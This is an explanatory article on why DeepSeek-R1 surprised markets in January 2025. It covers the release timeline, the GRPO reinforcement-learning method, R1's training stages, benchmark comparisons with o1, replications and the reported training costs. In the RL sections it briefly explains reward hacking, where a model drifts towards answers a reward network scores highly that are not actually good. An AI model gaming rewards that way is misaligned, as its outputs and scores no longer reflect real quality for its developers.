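# Why DeepSeek-R1 surprised markets and governments in January 2025 although its groundwork was public

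## What DeepSeek released and when the world reacted

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Anyone could download it for free, and by DeepSeek's own tests it was about as good at mathematics and programming as o1, which the American company OpenAI had released in full the month before. The big reaction came a week later, on Monday 27 January, when shares of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use, fell 17%, a loss that Fortune (2025) put at roughly $600 billion. The same day President Donald Trump told Republican members of Congress that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industry, according to DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025). By then V3, the earlier model on which DeepSeek had built R1, had been out for a month.

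By the standards of financial markets, this was old news. Explaining the delay requires being clear about who DeepSeek was and what it released on which day, because much of the commentary in late January conflated its products.

### The company

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou, China. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would set up a laboratory to work on artificial general intelligence (loosely, AI that can do most of what people can do), and in July it made the laboratory a separate company. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded the fund, runs DeepSeek. High-Flyer paid for the research. Venture capital firms were reluctant to invest because they doubted they could soon sell their stakes at a profit.

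DeepSeek was only eighteen months old when it released R1, but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had started buying Nvidia chips in bulk by 2021. He reportedly had 10,000 of them before the United States restricted their sale to China.

Few people outside the field knew any of this. On the day of the share fall, Dawn's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025) reported that "little is known" about the company.

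### Some terms

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text using its parameters, which are numbers that developers adjust during training. Most of the adjusting happens in pretraining, when developers run the model on an enormous body of text and correct it when it predicts badly. V3 has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but needs further training to answer questions dependably.

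A reasoning model has had further training that leads it to write out long intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. DeepSeek produced this behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries answers to problems and its developers adjust it towards those that score well. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for secondary-school pupils, DeepSeek measured 39.2% for V3 and 79.8% for R1, although both started from the same base model.

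OpenAI had led the way in reasoning models with o1-preview, which it released on 12 September 2024. In *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*, a discussion from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025) called reasoning a relatively new paradigm that many people saw as the most promising route for AI research. Sheehan was struck by how quickly DeepSeek had followed. Chinese companies had taken much longer to catch up with earlier American models.

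R1 is also an open-weight model, so anyone may download and run its trained parameters (the weights). OpenAI kept o1's weights private and showed customers only a summary of the chain of thought. DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 as "fully open-source", which is a bit generous. The *DeepSeek R1* entry in the OSAI Index, which grades how open AI models are, lists the pretraining data as undocumented apart from a claim about its amount. Still, the open weights matter a great deal for the question of surprise, because outsiders with enough hardware could test DeepSeek's claims from the first day.

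In 2022, the US introduced export controls that limit which advanced chips companies may sell to China. Winter-Levy argued that the controls only began to have a real effect in October 2023, and that DeepSeek bought most of its training chips while the sales were still legal. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version with slower connections between chips that Nvidia made for China to comply with the 2022 rules. The 2023 revision blocked sales of the H800 to China. Because of the controls, many Americans expected Chinese developers to stay well behind. Dawn wrote on 27 January that DeepSeek was upending "widely held views about US primacy in AI".

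### The order of events

DeepSeek announced its releases openly. Its release log for software developers has six entries between 25 July and 26 December 2024 alone (DeepSeek, 2024). The table below lists the key dates and what an outsider could obtain at each point.

| Date | Event | What outsiders could get |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2023 | DeepSeek releases its first model, for writing code | Weights |
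| February 2024 | DeepSeek publishes GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the RL algorithm it later used for R1 | Paper |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek releases V2 | Weights and paper |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | Use of the model, with a summary of its reasoning |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek releases R1-Lite-Preview | Free use on a website, 50 messages a day |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 | Weights and technical report |
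| 10 to 15 January 2025 | DeepSeek launches its phone app | Free use of V3 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | Weights, paper and free use |
| 26 or 27 January 2025 | The app reaches first place in the US App Store | R1, unchanged |
| 27 January 2025 | Nvidia's shares fall 17% | R1, unchanged |

DeepSeek's app made the company known to the general public, but sources differ on its launch date. Dawn gave 10 January, citing the app data firm Sensor Tower. Pandaily's *AI Assistant DeepSeek Official App Launched* gives 13 January and describes only an iPhone version. DeepSeek (2025) announced the app on 15 January, when it was on both Apple's and Google's stores. A launch in stages would explain all three dates.

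At that point the app ran on V3. Once R1 was out, users could try it through a "Deep Thinking" mode in the updated app, as Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version* noted at the time. American interest was modest at first. Appfigures' *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT* (2025) estimates that the app had about 99,000 iPhone downloads in the United States as of Thursday, presumably 23 January. The United States accounted for 15% of all iPhone downloads, compared with China's 35%, and ranked behind both Algeria and Egypt on Google's store.

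Appfigures ranked DeepSeek's app second in the US App Store on Sunday, behind ChatGPT, and by Monday it was first. The exact hour is unclear, but Bloomberg's *China’s DeepSeek Tops iPhone Downloads and Spurs AI Selloff* (2025) has a time stamp equivalent to 3:21 a.m. on Monday in New York, so the app probably reached first place late on Sunday or overnight. American stock exchanges opened a few hours later.

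Some of the coverage confused this sequence. *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, a wire story in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, dated the launch of DeepSeek's free assistant to "last week". The assistant was more than two weeks old by then, and R1 had come out the week before. Dawn reported a development cost of $5.6 million alongside the launch of "the DeepSeek AI programme last week", but that figure came from December's V3 report.

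The length of the delay depends on which product one counts from. It was 7 days if the news was that a free Chinese model could match o1, and 17 days counting from the launch of the app. If the news was that DeepSeek could train a strong model cheaply, the figures had been public for 32 days. If the news was simply that a Chinese laboratory had learned to build reasoning models, anyone could have found that out online 68 days earlier, on 20 November.

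### What was public before 20 January

It's common to hear that everything about R1 was public in advance. That is partly true, and the parts need separating.

R1's base model, V3, was already public. DeepSeek released its weights in December 2024 with a long technical report, which claimed performance comparable to the leading closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a small part of the network, using 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. Google had used this approach in 2020, and DeepSeek published a paper on its own version in January 2024. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) therefore concludes that the architecture should not have come as a surprise, but adds "with 20/20 hindsight!" That qualification matters because researchers published many mixture-of-experts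 papers in 2024, and someone reading them at the time had no clear sign that DeepSeek's would be especially important.

The training algorithm, GRPO, had also been public for almost a year, and DeepSeek had already used it on both V2 and V3.

The public had seen a rather limited preview of R1. DeepSeek (2024) claimed "o1-preview-level performance" for R1-Lite-Preview on two mathematics benchmarks and promised open models "soon". According to *Reasoning Revealed*, a newsletter article from the time, the company gave neither a release date nor licensing terms. The technology site Maginative noted that DeepSeek had also not shared detailed benchmarks or an in-depth account of the training. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* later explained that the preview model had fewer parameters than R1.

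People who follow the field noticed the preview in November. The Decoder ran the headline *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* two months before 27 January, although nobody could download the weights yet. On LessWrong, an internet forum where AI is a popular subject, one user spent the day of the release testing the model and reported the results in *DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview was announced today*. In competition mathematics at secondary-school level it seemed exactly as good as o1-preview, so the user doubted that DeepSeek had merely tuned it to the benchmarks. At understanding a short story it did noticeably worse than the original GPT-4, a model from early 2023. This was one person's experiment, but it reflects the evidence available in November quite well. DeepSeek had clearly got the method working in mathematics, but the model's abilities were uneven. Someone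 in the same discussion also pointed out that the full o1 was substantially stronger than o1-preview, so matching the preview did not put DeepSeek level with OpenAI.

In the February 2025 revision of the V3 report, DeepSeek described using "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model" to write some of V3's training examples, a form of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. If the December 2024 version had the same passage, a careful reader could have known by the end of that year that R1 existed and that DeepSeek thought it good enough to help train V3.

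DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the date of the "Release DeepSeek-R1" entry on its page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The accompanying technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes how the company applied GRPO to the V3 base model. DeepSeek also released six smaller models distilled from R1. These mattered because the full model is far too big for a home computer. The licence allowed commercial use and let other companies train their own models on R1's outputs. DeepSeek also offered paid access to R1 at $2.19 per million tokens of output.

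Only part of R1's groundwork was public before its release. On 19 January 2025, an outsider could run V3, study GRPO and try a smaller relative of R1. From these, a specialist might well have predicted that DeepSeek would soon release a strong open-weight reasoning model. But nobody outside the company could check whether it matched o1, or follow the full recipe, until 20 January.

### The question that remains

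Military historians and intelligence analysts use the term "strategic surprise" for a rival's action that decision-makers neither expected nor prepared for. The usual explanation is concealment. DeepSeek did hold R1 back while finishing it, as any company would, and it has never published its training data. But concealment doesn't easily explain the week from 20 to 27 January, when the weights and the paper were free to all. Inattention, a failure to look at public information or act on it, fits that week better. However, some people tested the preview the day it came out, and inattention does little to explain why their findings didn't spread. Some readers may also have seen the claims and not believed them, or believed them but misjudged their importance. The explanation may differ between investors and governments.

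## The reasoning method and how much of it was already public

DeepSeek trained R1 with an algorithm it had published eleven months earlier in a paper about mathematics. But most of what made R1 good was how DeepSeek used the algorithm, which it did not explain until January 2025.

### The algorithm of February 2024

In RL, the developer needs a way to tell whether an answer is better or worse than the model's usual standard. The common method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), dates from 2017 and uses a second neural network, the critic, to predict the model's score. An answer earns credit only if it beats the prediction. The critic is usually about as large as the model, so it uses a lot of memory and computing time. It's also hard to train, because it has to make a prediction at every token, while the score normally arrives only at the end of the answer.

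Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, got rid of the critic. Their algorithm, GRPO, compares several answers by the same model to the same question and treats their average score as the standard. One round goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question. It picks its words partly at random, so the answers differ. Shao and colleagues used groups of 64.
2. A scoring system gives each answer a score.
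3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in above-average answers become more likely and the tokens in below-average answers become less likely, within a limit on how far one update can go.

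If the scores in a group of G answers are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes four answers, one of them correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Answer | Score | Score minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
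| The correct answer | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| Each of the three wrong answers | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Shao and colleagues do not specify which of the two usual standard deviation formulas they use. Dividing by three instead of four gives advantages of 1.5 and −0.5, which changes the size of the adjustment but not its direction.

If three of the four answers are correct, the scores reverse, with each correct answer getting 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. The rarer result always gets the stronger push. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a later paper on RL for reasoning, describes a variant of GRPO that discards such groups.

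The model's starting ability therefore matters a great deal. If it gets a question right one time in ten, a group of 64 answers will almost certainly include a correct one. If it gets the question right one time in a thousand, the chance is only about 6%, and most of the computing spent on that question is wasted.

The limit in step 4 comes from PPO. Let ρ be the probability that the updated model gives to a token, divided by the probability that the old model gave it. For each token, training pushes up this quantity:

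$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\varepsilon,\ 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number that the developer chooses. With ε at 0.2, for example, if a token in a correct answer had a probability of 50%, the model gets no further credit for raising it above 60%. This keeps the model from shifting too sharply towards whatever happened to work in one batch. A separate penalty discourages it from drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

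GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which is crude. If a correct answer contains a pointless detour, GRPO reinforces the detour too. The method relies on useful steps appearing more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, over a very large number of answers.

Shao and colleagues tried GRPO on a model with 7 billion parameters, about a hundredth of V3's size. Its score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. That was very good for its size (they list GPT-4 at 52.9%), and the model also improved on Chinese mathematics tests that were not used in the RL. But a five-point gain doesn't usually lead people to change their forecasts.

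The set-up also differed from R1's in ways that probably mattered. The model had already been trained on 776,000 worked examples before RL began. A reward model, another neural network trained to judge answers, supplied the scores. Shao and colleagues capped each answer at 1,024 tokens, which left little room for the long chains of thought that later made R1 famous.

### R1-Zero

In January 2025 DeepSeek applied the same algorithm to a much larger model, the base version of V3. It trained the model with RL without first giving it any worked examples, and named the result R1-Zero.

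According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company scored answers with only two simple rules, neither of which graded the reasoning itself. The first checked whether the answer was correct. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and a program compared it with the known solution. For programming problems, a program ran the code against a set of tests. The second rule checked the format, giving credit when the model put its reasoning between two markers before answering.

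DeepSeek deliberately avoided a learned reward model. In large-scale RL, a model can drift towards answers that the reward network scores highly but that aren't good, a problem known as reward hacking. A rule that compares two numbers is much harder to exploit, but rule-based rewards only work for questions with a checkable answer. DeepSeek even left out mathematical proofs, because it's difficult for a program to check whether a proof is correct.

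Over thousands of training steps, the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. When DeepSeek had it answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer, the score was 86.7%. The answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although the model was not rewarded for length. The model also began to revisit earlier steps and try different approaches within an answer. Presumably, answers that did this were correct more often, so RL made them more common.

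R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and mixed several languages. The model was also much stronger in mathematics than in programming. DeepSeek estimated its rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site that uses chess-style ratings, at 1,444, compared with 1,843 for the version of o1 whose results OpenAI had reported in September 2024.

DeepSeek also ran the same kind of RL on a smaller base model, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. After more than 10,000 steps, it reached 47.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero's 71.0%. This single comparison can't isolate the cause, because the two base models differ in more than size. Still, the result fits how GRPO works, since a weaker model produces fewer correct answers to learn from. DeepSeek concluded that further advances may still require stronger base models and more RL.

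### From R1-Zero to R1

People who remember R1 as "pure RL" are thinking of R1-Zero. DeepSeek reports that it trained R1 itself in four stages.

DeepSeek first trained V3's base model on a few thousand worked examples with long, readable chains of thought. Much of this material came from R1-Zero. According to a later, expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1*, the company kept R1-Zero's correct and readable answers and had V3 and human annotators tidy them up. It wanted a first-person, conversational style because users like it. It also warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that the style reflects DeepSeek's design choices, not human-like intelligence.

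The second stage used RL with GRPO, as R1-Zero did, but added a reward for sticking to one language. DeepSeek found that this reward made the model slightly worse at solving problems but kept it for readability.

In the third stage, DeepSeek used the model from stage two to write many solutions and discarded the wrong or messy ones. That left about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 on other subjects, such as writing and translation. It then went back to the original V3 base model and trained it on all 800,000. The last stage was another round of RL. Rules still scored answers to mathematics, programming and logic questions, while learned reward models scored the helpfulness and harmlessness of answers to general requests.

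The January 2025 version of the R1 paper left out how many questions DeepSeek had used for reinforcement learning. The expanded version reports between 80,000 and 90,000 reasoning questions with checkable answers, plus 66,000 general ones. That is surprisingly few, since Shao and colleagues had used about 144,000 mathematics questions on their small model in 2024. R1's success doesn't seem to have depended on a huge secret collection of problems.

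### The scores against o1

The table below shows results DeepSeek published in January 2025. GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, and MATH-500 is 500 problems from MATH.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 39.2% | 90.2% | 59.1% | 1,134 |
| R1-Zero | 71.0% | 95.9% | 73.3% | 1,444 |
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 2,029 |
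| o1, September 2024 version | 74.4% | 94.8% | 77.3% | 1,843 |
| o1, December 2024 version | 79.2% | 96.4% | 75.7% | 2,061 |

R1 and the December version of o1 performed about equally on AIME. The contest has only 30 questions a year across its two papers, so their 0.6-point gap amounts to less than one question. MATH-500 is even less useful for comparing them, since V3 scored 90.2% without any long reasoning. The o1 figures come from OpenAI's own reports because DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so the two companies did not run the tests under identical conditions.

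Outside mathematics and contest programming, o1 kept a clear lead on some benchmarks. It scored 47.0% to R1's 30.1% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. On Aider, one of two benchmarks closer to everyday software work, it scored 61.7% to R1's 53.3%, though the two models were about equal on the other. The claim that R1 was "on par with o1" was fair for mathematics but overstated its general knowledge.

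On 17 September 2025, Nature published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) after peer review, which is rare for a commercial AI model. Nature Asia gives the scores on a mathematics benchmark as 77.9% for R1-Zero and 79.8% for R1. R1's score matches its AIME score in the January version of the paper, but R1-Zero's is almost seven points higher, which a longer training run could explain. The gap between the two models therefore fell from 8.8 points to 1.9. On this test at least, the three extra stages and the 800,000 examples added very little accuracy to what RL on the base model had already achieved.

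The January version of the paper included a passage in which R1-Zero's output included the phrase "aha moment" partway through an algebra problem, which DeepSeek presented as a display of "the power and beauty of reinforcement learning". According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team responded to peer review by toning down its human-like descriptions of the model and adding details about the training data and safety. Subbarao Kambhampati, an Arizona State University computer scientist who reviewed the paper, said in Science News's *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the company had "basically showed its hand".

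### What the preview had shown in November

DeepSeek had already revealed some of its progress on 20 November 2024, when it put R1-Lite-Preview on its website. In a brief announcement, DeepSeek claimed that the model matched o1-preview on AIME and MATH. It also published a chart in which the model's AIME score rose steadily as its chains of thought got longer. The chart suggested that DeepSeek could improve results by letting a model reason for longer instead of making it bigger, an approach that OpenAI's o1 models had introduced.

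Users could also read the full chain of thought, which OpenAI kept hidden. This made the preview much more convincing than a table of scores, because anyone could type in a new problem and watch the model work through it. In *DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview was announced today*, a LessWrong user who had tested the model was struck that it allowed 50 free messages a day, since OpenAI gave paying subscribers only 30 o1-preview messages a week. The user guessed that DeepSeek had found a much cheaper way to run such a model, but admitted to being confused.

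DeepSeek published no paper with the preview, and its announcement did not connect the model to GRPO. However, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, *DeepSeek Takes On OpenAI, Robots Fold Laundry, Amazon and Anthropic Expand Partnership*, reported that the preview used a smaller base model than DeepSeek 2.5, which has 236 billion parameters.

### What a specialist could have predicted on 1 January 2025

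On 26 December, DeepSeek released V3, a much larger and far stronger base model than the fairly small one it had used for its reasoning preview. DeepSeek already had a method for training reasoning models, and outsiders had confirmed that it worked in mathematics. From this public information, a specialist on New Year's Day could have made the obvious forecast that DeepSeek would apply the method to V3, release the promised open model within months and beat the preview with it.

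Whether R1 would match the full version of o1 was harder to predict, because DeepSeek's preview had matched only o1-preview. A careful forecaster might have said it was quite possible but far from certain.

Alibaba's open-weight reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, released in late 2024, also gave some reason for caution. It scored 50.0% on AIME in DeepSeek's tests.

A specialist could not have known how simple the method was. Researchers had been trying several ways to reach o1's level, and it wasn't clear from DeepSeek's own publications which one it would use. Shao and colleagues had tested GRPO with a score for the final answer and also with a score for each reasoning step. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that scoring each step ran into trouble at scale, because steps are hard to define and to check automatically, and because the scoring network invites reward hacking. DeepSeek also tried tree search,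 the technique behind the Go program AlphaGo, in which a program explores many possible continuations before choosing one. Language offers far more possible next moves than a board game does, and DeepSeek couldn't train a network to judge unfinished answers well enough to guide the search.

These failures were also news. They gave any laboratory spending its budget on step-by-step scoring or tree search in January 2025 a good reason to try the cheaper option first. DeepSeek added that its failures don't prove these methods can't work.

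Even a close reader of the GRPO paper could have drawn the wrong lesson from it, because GRPO itself may not have been essential. In the expanded version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek compares it with PPO on a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings, but came close to GRPO once DeepSeek had tuned one of them. GRPO's advantage was that it needed less memory and less tuning, which matters a lot to a company with a limited supply of chips but doesn't give a model new abilities. The finding that a strong base model, checkable questions and a great deal of RL were enough to produce reasoning first appeared in January, and DeepSeek claims to be the first to have shown this in open research.

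The free weights were also new on 20 January, although DeepSeek had promised them in November. They let outsiders test R1 and let any company use its output to train small models of its own. When DeepSeek trained Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter base model on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, the model scored 72.6% on AIME, compared with 47.0% after training by RL alone.

### The first replications

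The paper left out quite a lot. In a thread titled *DeepSeek-R1* on the forum of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a definition of open-source AI, one contributor complained that DeepSeek had released neither the training data nor the code for processing it and training the model, and called this the "secret sauce". What other people managed to do without the data and code is the best evidence of whether the omissions mattered.

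A group at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the doctoral student Jiayi Pan, was the first to reproduce R1-Zero's method. *TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The published training script uses two graphics processors. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30*, the team started with a base model, a prompt and a reward for correct solutions, and by the end the model was checking its own work and searching through alternatives. The $30 cost is Pan's own figure.

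Countdown is a single kind of puzzle, a program can check any solution instantly, and a model that plays it well is still far less capable than o1. TinyZero therefore provides little evidence about whether DeepSeek's headline scores were accurate. It does show that a handful of university researchers could read the description of R1-Zero, build a small version and see the same kind of behaviour appear within days. The project's suggested citation is dated Friday 24 January 2025, the last trading day before Nvidia's shares fell.

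Hugging Face's *Open R1* project set out to reproduce the full model by building "the missing pieces of the R1 pipeline", including the training data and scripts that DeepSeek had not released. One week in, the project reported that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published results on MATH-500. This only required running models that DeepSeek had already trained, so it confirmed the scores but did not test the training recipe. Rebuilding R1 from scratch would take far more computing power than training a model on a puzzle game, as well as a substitute for the 800,000 examples.

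Later researchers kept the core of the method and dropped some of the rest. *Reasoning Curriculum* credits GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to R1's success, but its own recipe rewards only correctness, on the grounds that rewarding a particular format can hinder exploration. The recipe also omits the penalty for drifting from the reference model, so both of these ingredients of the method DeepSeek described in January 2025 were evidently optional.

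## The training cost and how it was misread

When DeepSeek released V3, it also published a training cost of $5.576 million. The figure covered only the final training run, which produced the released model, and was believable for that run. By late January 2025 many people were treating it as the cost of R1, or of DeepSeek's whole effort.

### What made the run cheap

Most of the saving came from doing less arithmetic. In V3's mixture-of-experts design, most layers contain 256 small networks called experts. A layer scores each expert on how well it suits a token and uses only the best eight, plus one shared expert that handles every token. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculated in *What went into training DeepSeek R1* that the selectable experts hold about 653 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters. If V3 used all its parameters for every token, instead of 37 billion,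 the run would have needed about 18 times as much arithmetic.

The design works badly if a few experts get most of the tokens, because the rest learn little and their chips sit idle. The usual remedy is a training penalty for uneven use, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on a simpler method, slightly lowering the selection scores of overloaded experts and raising those of underused ones after every training step.

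DeepSeek also compressed the model's attention memory, using a method it had published with V2 in May 2024. To write the next word, a language model looks back over the earlier tokens. It keeps two lists of numbers for each of them, a key and a value, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In a long conversation this store, the KV cache, takes up a lot of memory. As DeepSeek explained in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), its method, Multi-head Latent Attention (MLA), stores a much shorter list instead. If h is the model's internal description of a token, then:

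$$c = W_{\text{down}}\,h, \qquad k = W_{k}\,c, \qquad v = W_{v}\,c$$

The model learns the matrices W during training. It stores c, plus a small extra key that records the token's position, and rebuilds the full key k and value v when it needs them. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a newsletter from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the reduction in cache at about 93%. Earlier methods also shrank the cache, but according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), they performed worse than standard attention, while MLA performed better. That claim rests on DeepSeek's own V2 experiments, and Epoch AI wasn't sure how far to trust them. MLA mostly makes V3 cheap to use, whereas DeepSeek credited the mixture of experts with making training cheap.

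The third saving was 8-bit arithmetic. Developers usually train with 16-bit numbers, and halving the length can in theory double the speed of the main calculations. But an 8-bit number can take only 256 different values, so scaling a large table of numbers to fit its biggest entry can round away many of the small ones. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, added up the results in 32-bit arithmetic and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. It tested the method on two smaller models, training on about a trillion tokens, and their prediction error stayed within 0.25% of that of 16-bit training. DeepSeek claimed to be the first to show that this works on an extremely large model. Patel and colleagues wrote that leading American laboratories had been doing it for some time. Both could be right, since those laboratories publish little about their training.

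Moving data between chips was harder, because the experts for one token sit on different chips and the H800's connections are slow. Epoch AI estimated that sending tokens to their experts, in one direction and over the slower links, would have taken more than 11 days. With the return traffic and the rest of the training step included, communication could have taken longer than the whole 55-day run. DeepSeek programmed the chips to calculate and communicate at the same time, and limited each token to experts on at most four of its eight-chip machines.

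### Rebuilding the $5.576 million

DeepSeek measured the computing used for training in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip (a graphics processing unit) running for one hour. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, each trillion tokens of training text took 3.7 days on 2,048 chips, or about 180,000 GPU-hours. The full 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Two smaller stages followed, one to let the model handle longer texts and one to turn it into a useful assistant.

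| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek assumed that renting an H800 costs $2 an hour. It runs its own data centre, as the investor Kevin Xu said in the ChinaTalk interview *DeepSeek*, so the total is an estimate of what a customer renting the chips would have paid for the run. At $3 an hour, the total would be $8.4 million. DeepSeek's main claim was the number of GPU-hours, which a reader could have checked in December 2024.

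The standard estimate is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. Two of these are for the model's prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and four are for working out how to correct it. For V3 that gives:

$$6 \times 37\ \text{billion} \times 14.8\ \text{trillion} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{operations}$$

The training run's operations, spread over 2.664 million GPU-hours, come to about 340 trillion a second for each chip. Epoch AI put the maximum for the slower version of the H800 at 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the chips would have been running at about 23% of their top speed. That is fairly low but believable, given how much the chips had to communicate with each other. Had DeepSeek claimed a tenth of the hours, the chips would have had to exceed their maximum speed. Epoch AI found no sign that DeepSeek was underreporting and thought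 the bigger puzzle was why the run had cost so much.

The arithmetic shows that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with each other, but not that they are true. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (Amodei), an essay from late January 2025, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic accepted the $6 million figure but noted that outsiders can verify only part of it. They can download V3 and count its parameters, but they can't count the tokens it was trained on.

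Some people doubted the figure because V3 seemed too good for a model trained with so little computing. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, took about twice as much computing to train and scored well below V3. Epoch AI attributed V3's efficiency mainly to better methods, several of which Llama 3 lacked.

### What the figure left out

Straight after giving the $5.576 million figure in the V3 report, DeepSeek wrote that it excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment tests a component by removing it and seeing how much worse the model gets. But the report's abstract gives 2.788 million GPU-hours as the cost of V3's "full training" without mentioning these exclusions.

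DeepSeek's figure excludes large costs. Patel and colleagues wrote that MLA alone took a team several months to develop, and the figure also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. In *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, the Stanford researcher Mok found no substantive evidence against DeepSeek's number but thought the company had chosen the accounting method that made it look most economical. That seems right, although DeepSeek did state its method and its assumed price.

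The qualification mostly disappeared once the story spread beyond specialists. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* reported that R1 had taken "only" $6 million and 2,048 chips to train. Those figures were for V3, and DeepSeek had not yet published the cost of the training that turned V3 into R1.

A larger mistake was to compare one training run with the budgets of whole companies. *DeepSeek made it even harder for US AI companies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the story that spread quickly after R1's release, that a small Chinese company had matched "billion-dollar American models for mere millions". American companies do spend billions, but that money pays for research, staff and data centres as well as final training runs. Amodei rejected the comparison and said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's best models at the time, had cost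 "a few $10M's" to train.

On 27 January, the day the shares fell, the technology newsletter Stratechery quoted DeepSeek's warning in full, checked the arithmetic and concluded that "you can't replicate DeepSeek the company for $5.576 million".

Some corrections then made the opposite mistake. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim* contrasted the $5.576 million with "true costs" of $1.6 billion. The larger number was SemiAnalysis's estimate of what DeepSeek had spent on servers for all its work, so it wasn't evidence that the smaller one was false.

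Even careful readers misread the figure. Allen, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, rightly objected to the comparison with American spending in *DeepSeek*, his testimony to a congressional subcommittee. But he also said that the figure left out post-training, for which the table above includes 5,000 GPU-hours.

### What R1 added to the bill

The paper DeepSeek published with R1 in January 2025 gave no cost for the reinforcement learning. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had left it out deliberately, because the true amount of computing would show that the company had more chips than it had publicly suggested.

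Epoch AI instead estimated the cost from the paper. It assumed 8,000 training steps, with 1,024 questions per step, 64 answers to each question and an average answer of 4,000 tokens, which comes to about 2 trillion tokens of answers. It estimated that turning V3 into R1 cost roughly $1 million in total, but warned that the number of questions per step was a guess and could easily be double the true figure.

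DeepSeek gave its own numbers in September 2025, in the expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1*. At the same $2 an hour they work out as follows:

| Work | Chips and time | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 512 H800s for 198 hours | 101,376 | $202,752 |
| Training R1 | 512 H800s for 80 hours | 40,960 | $81,920 |
| Producing training examples | Not stated | 5,000 | $10,000 |
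| Total | | 147,336 | $294,672 |

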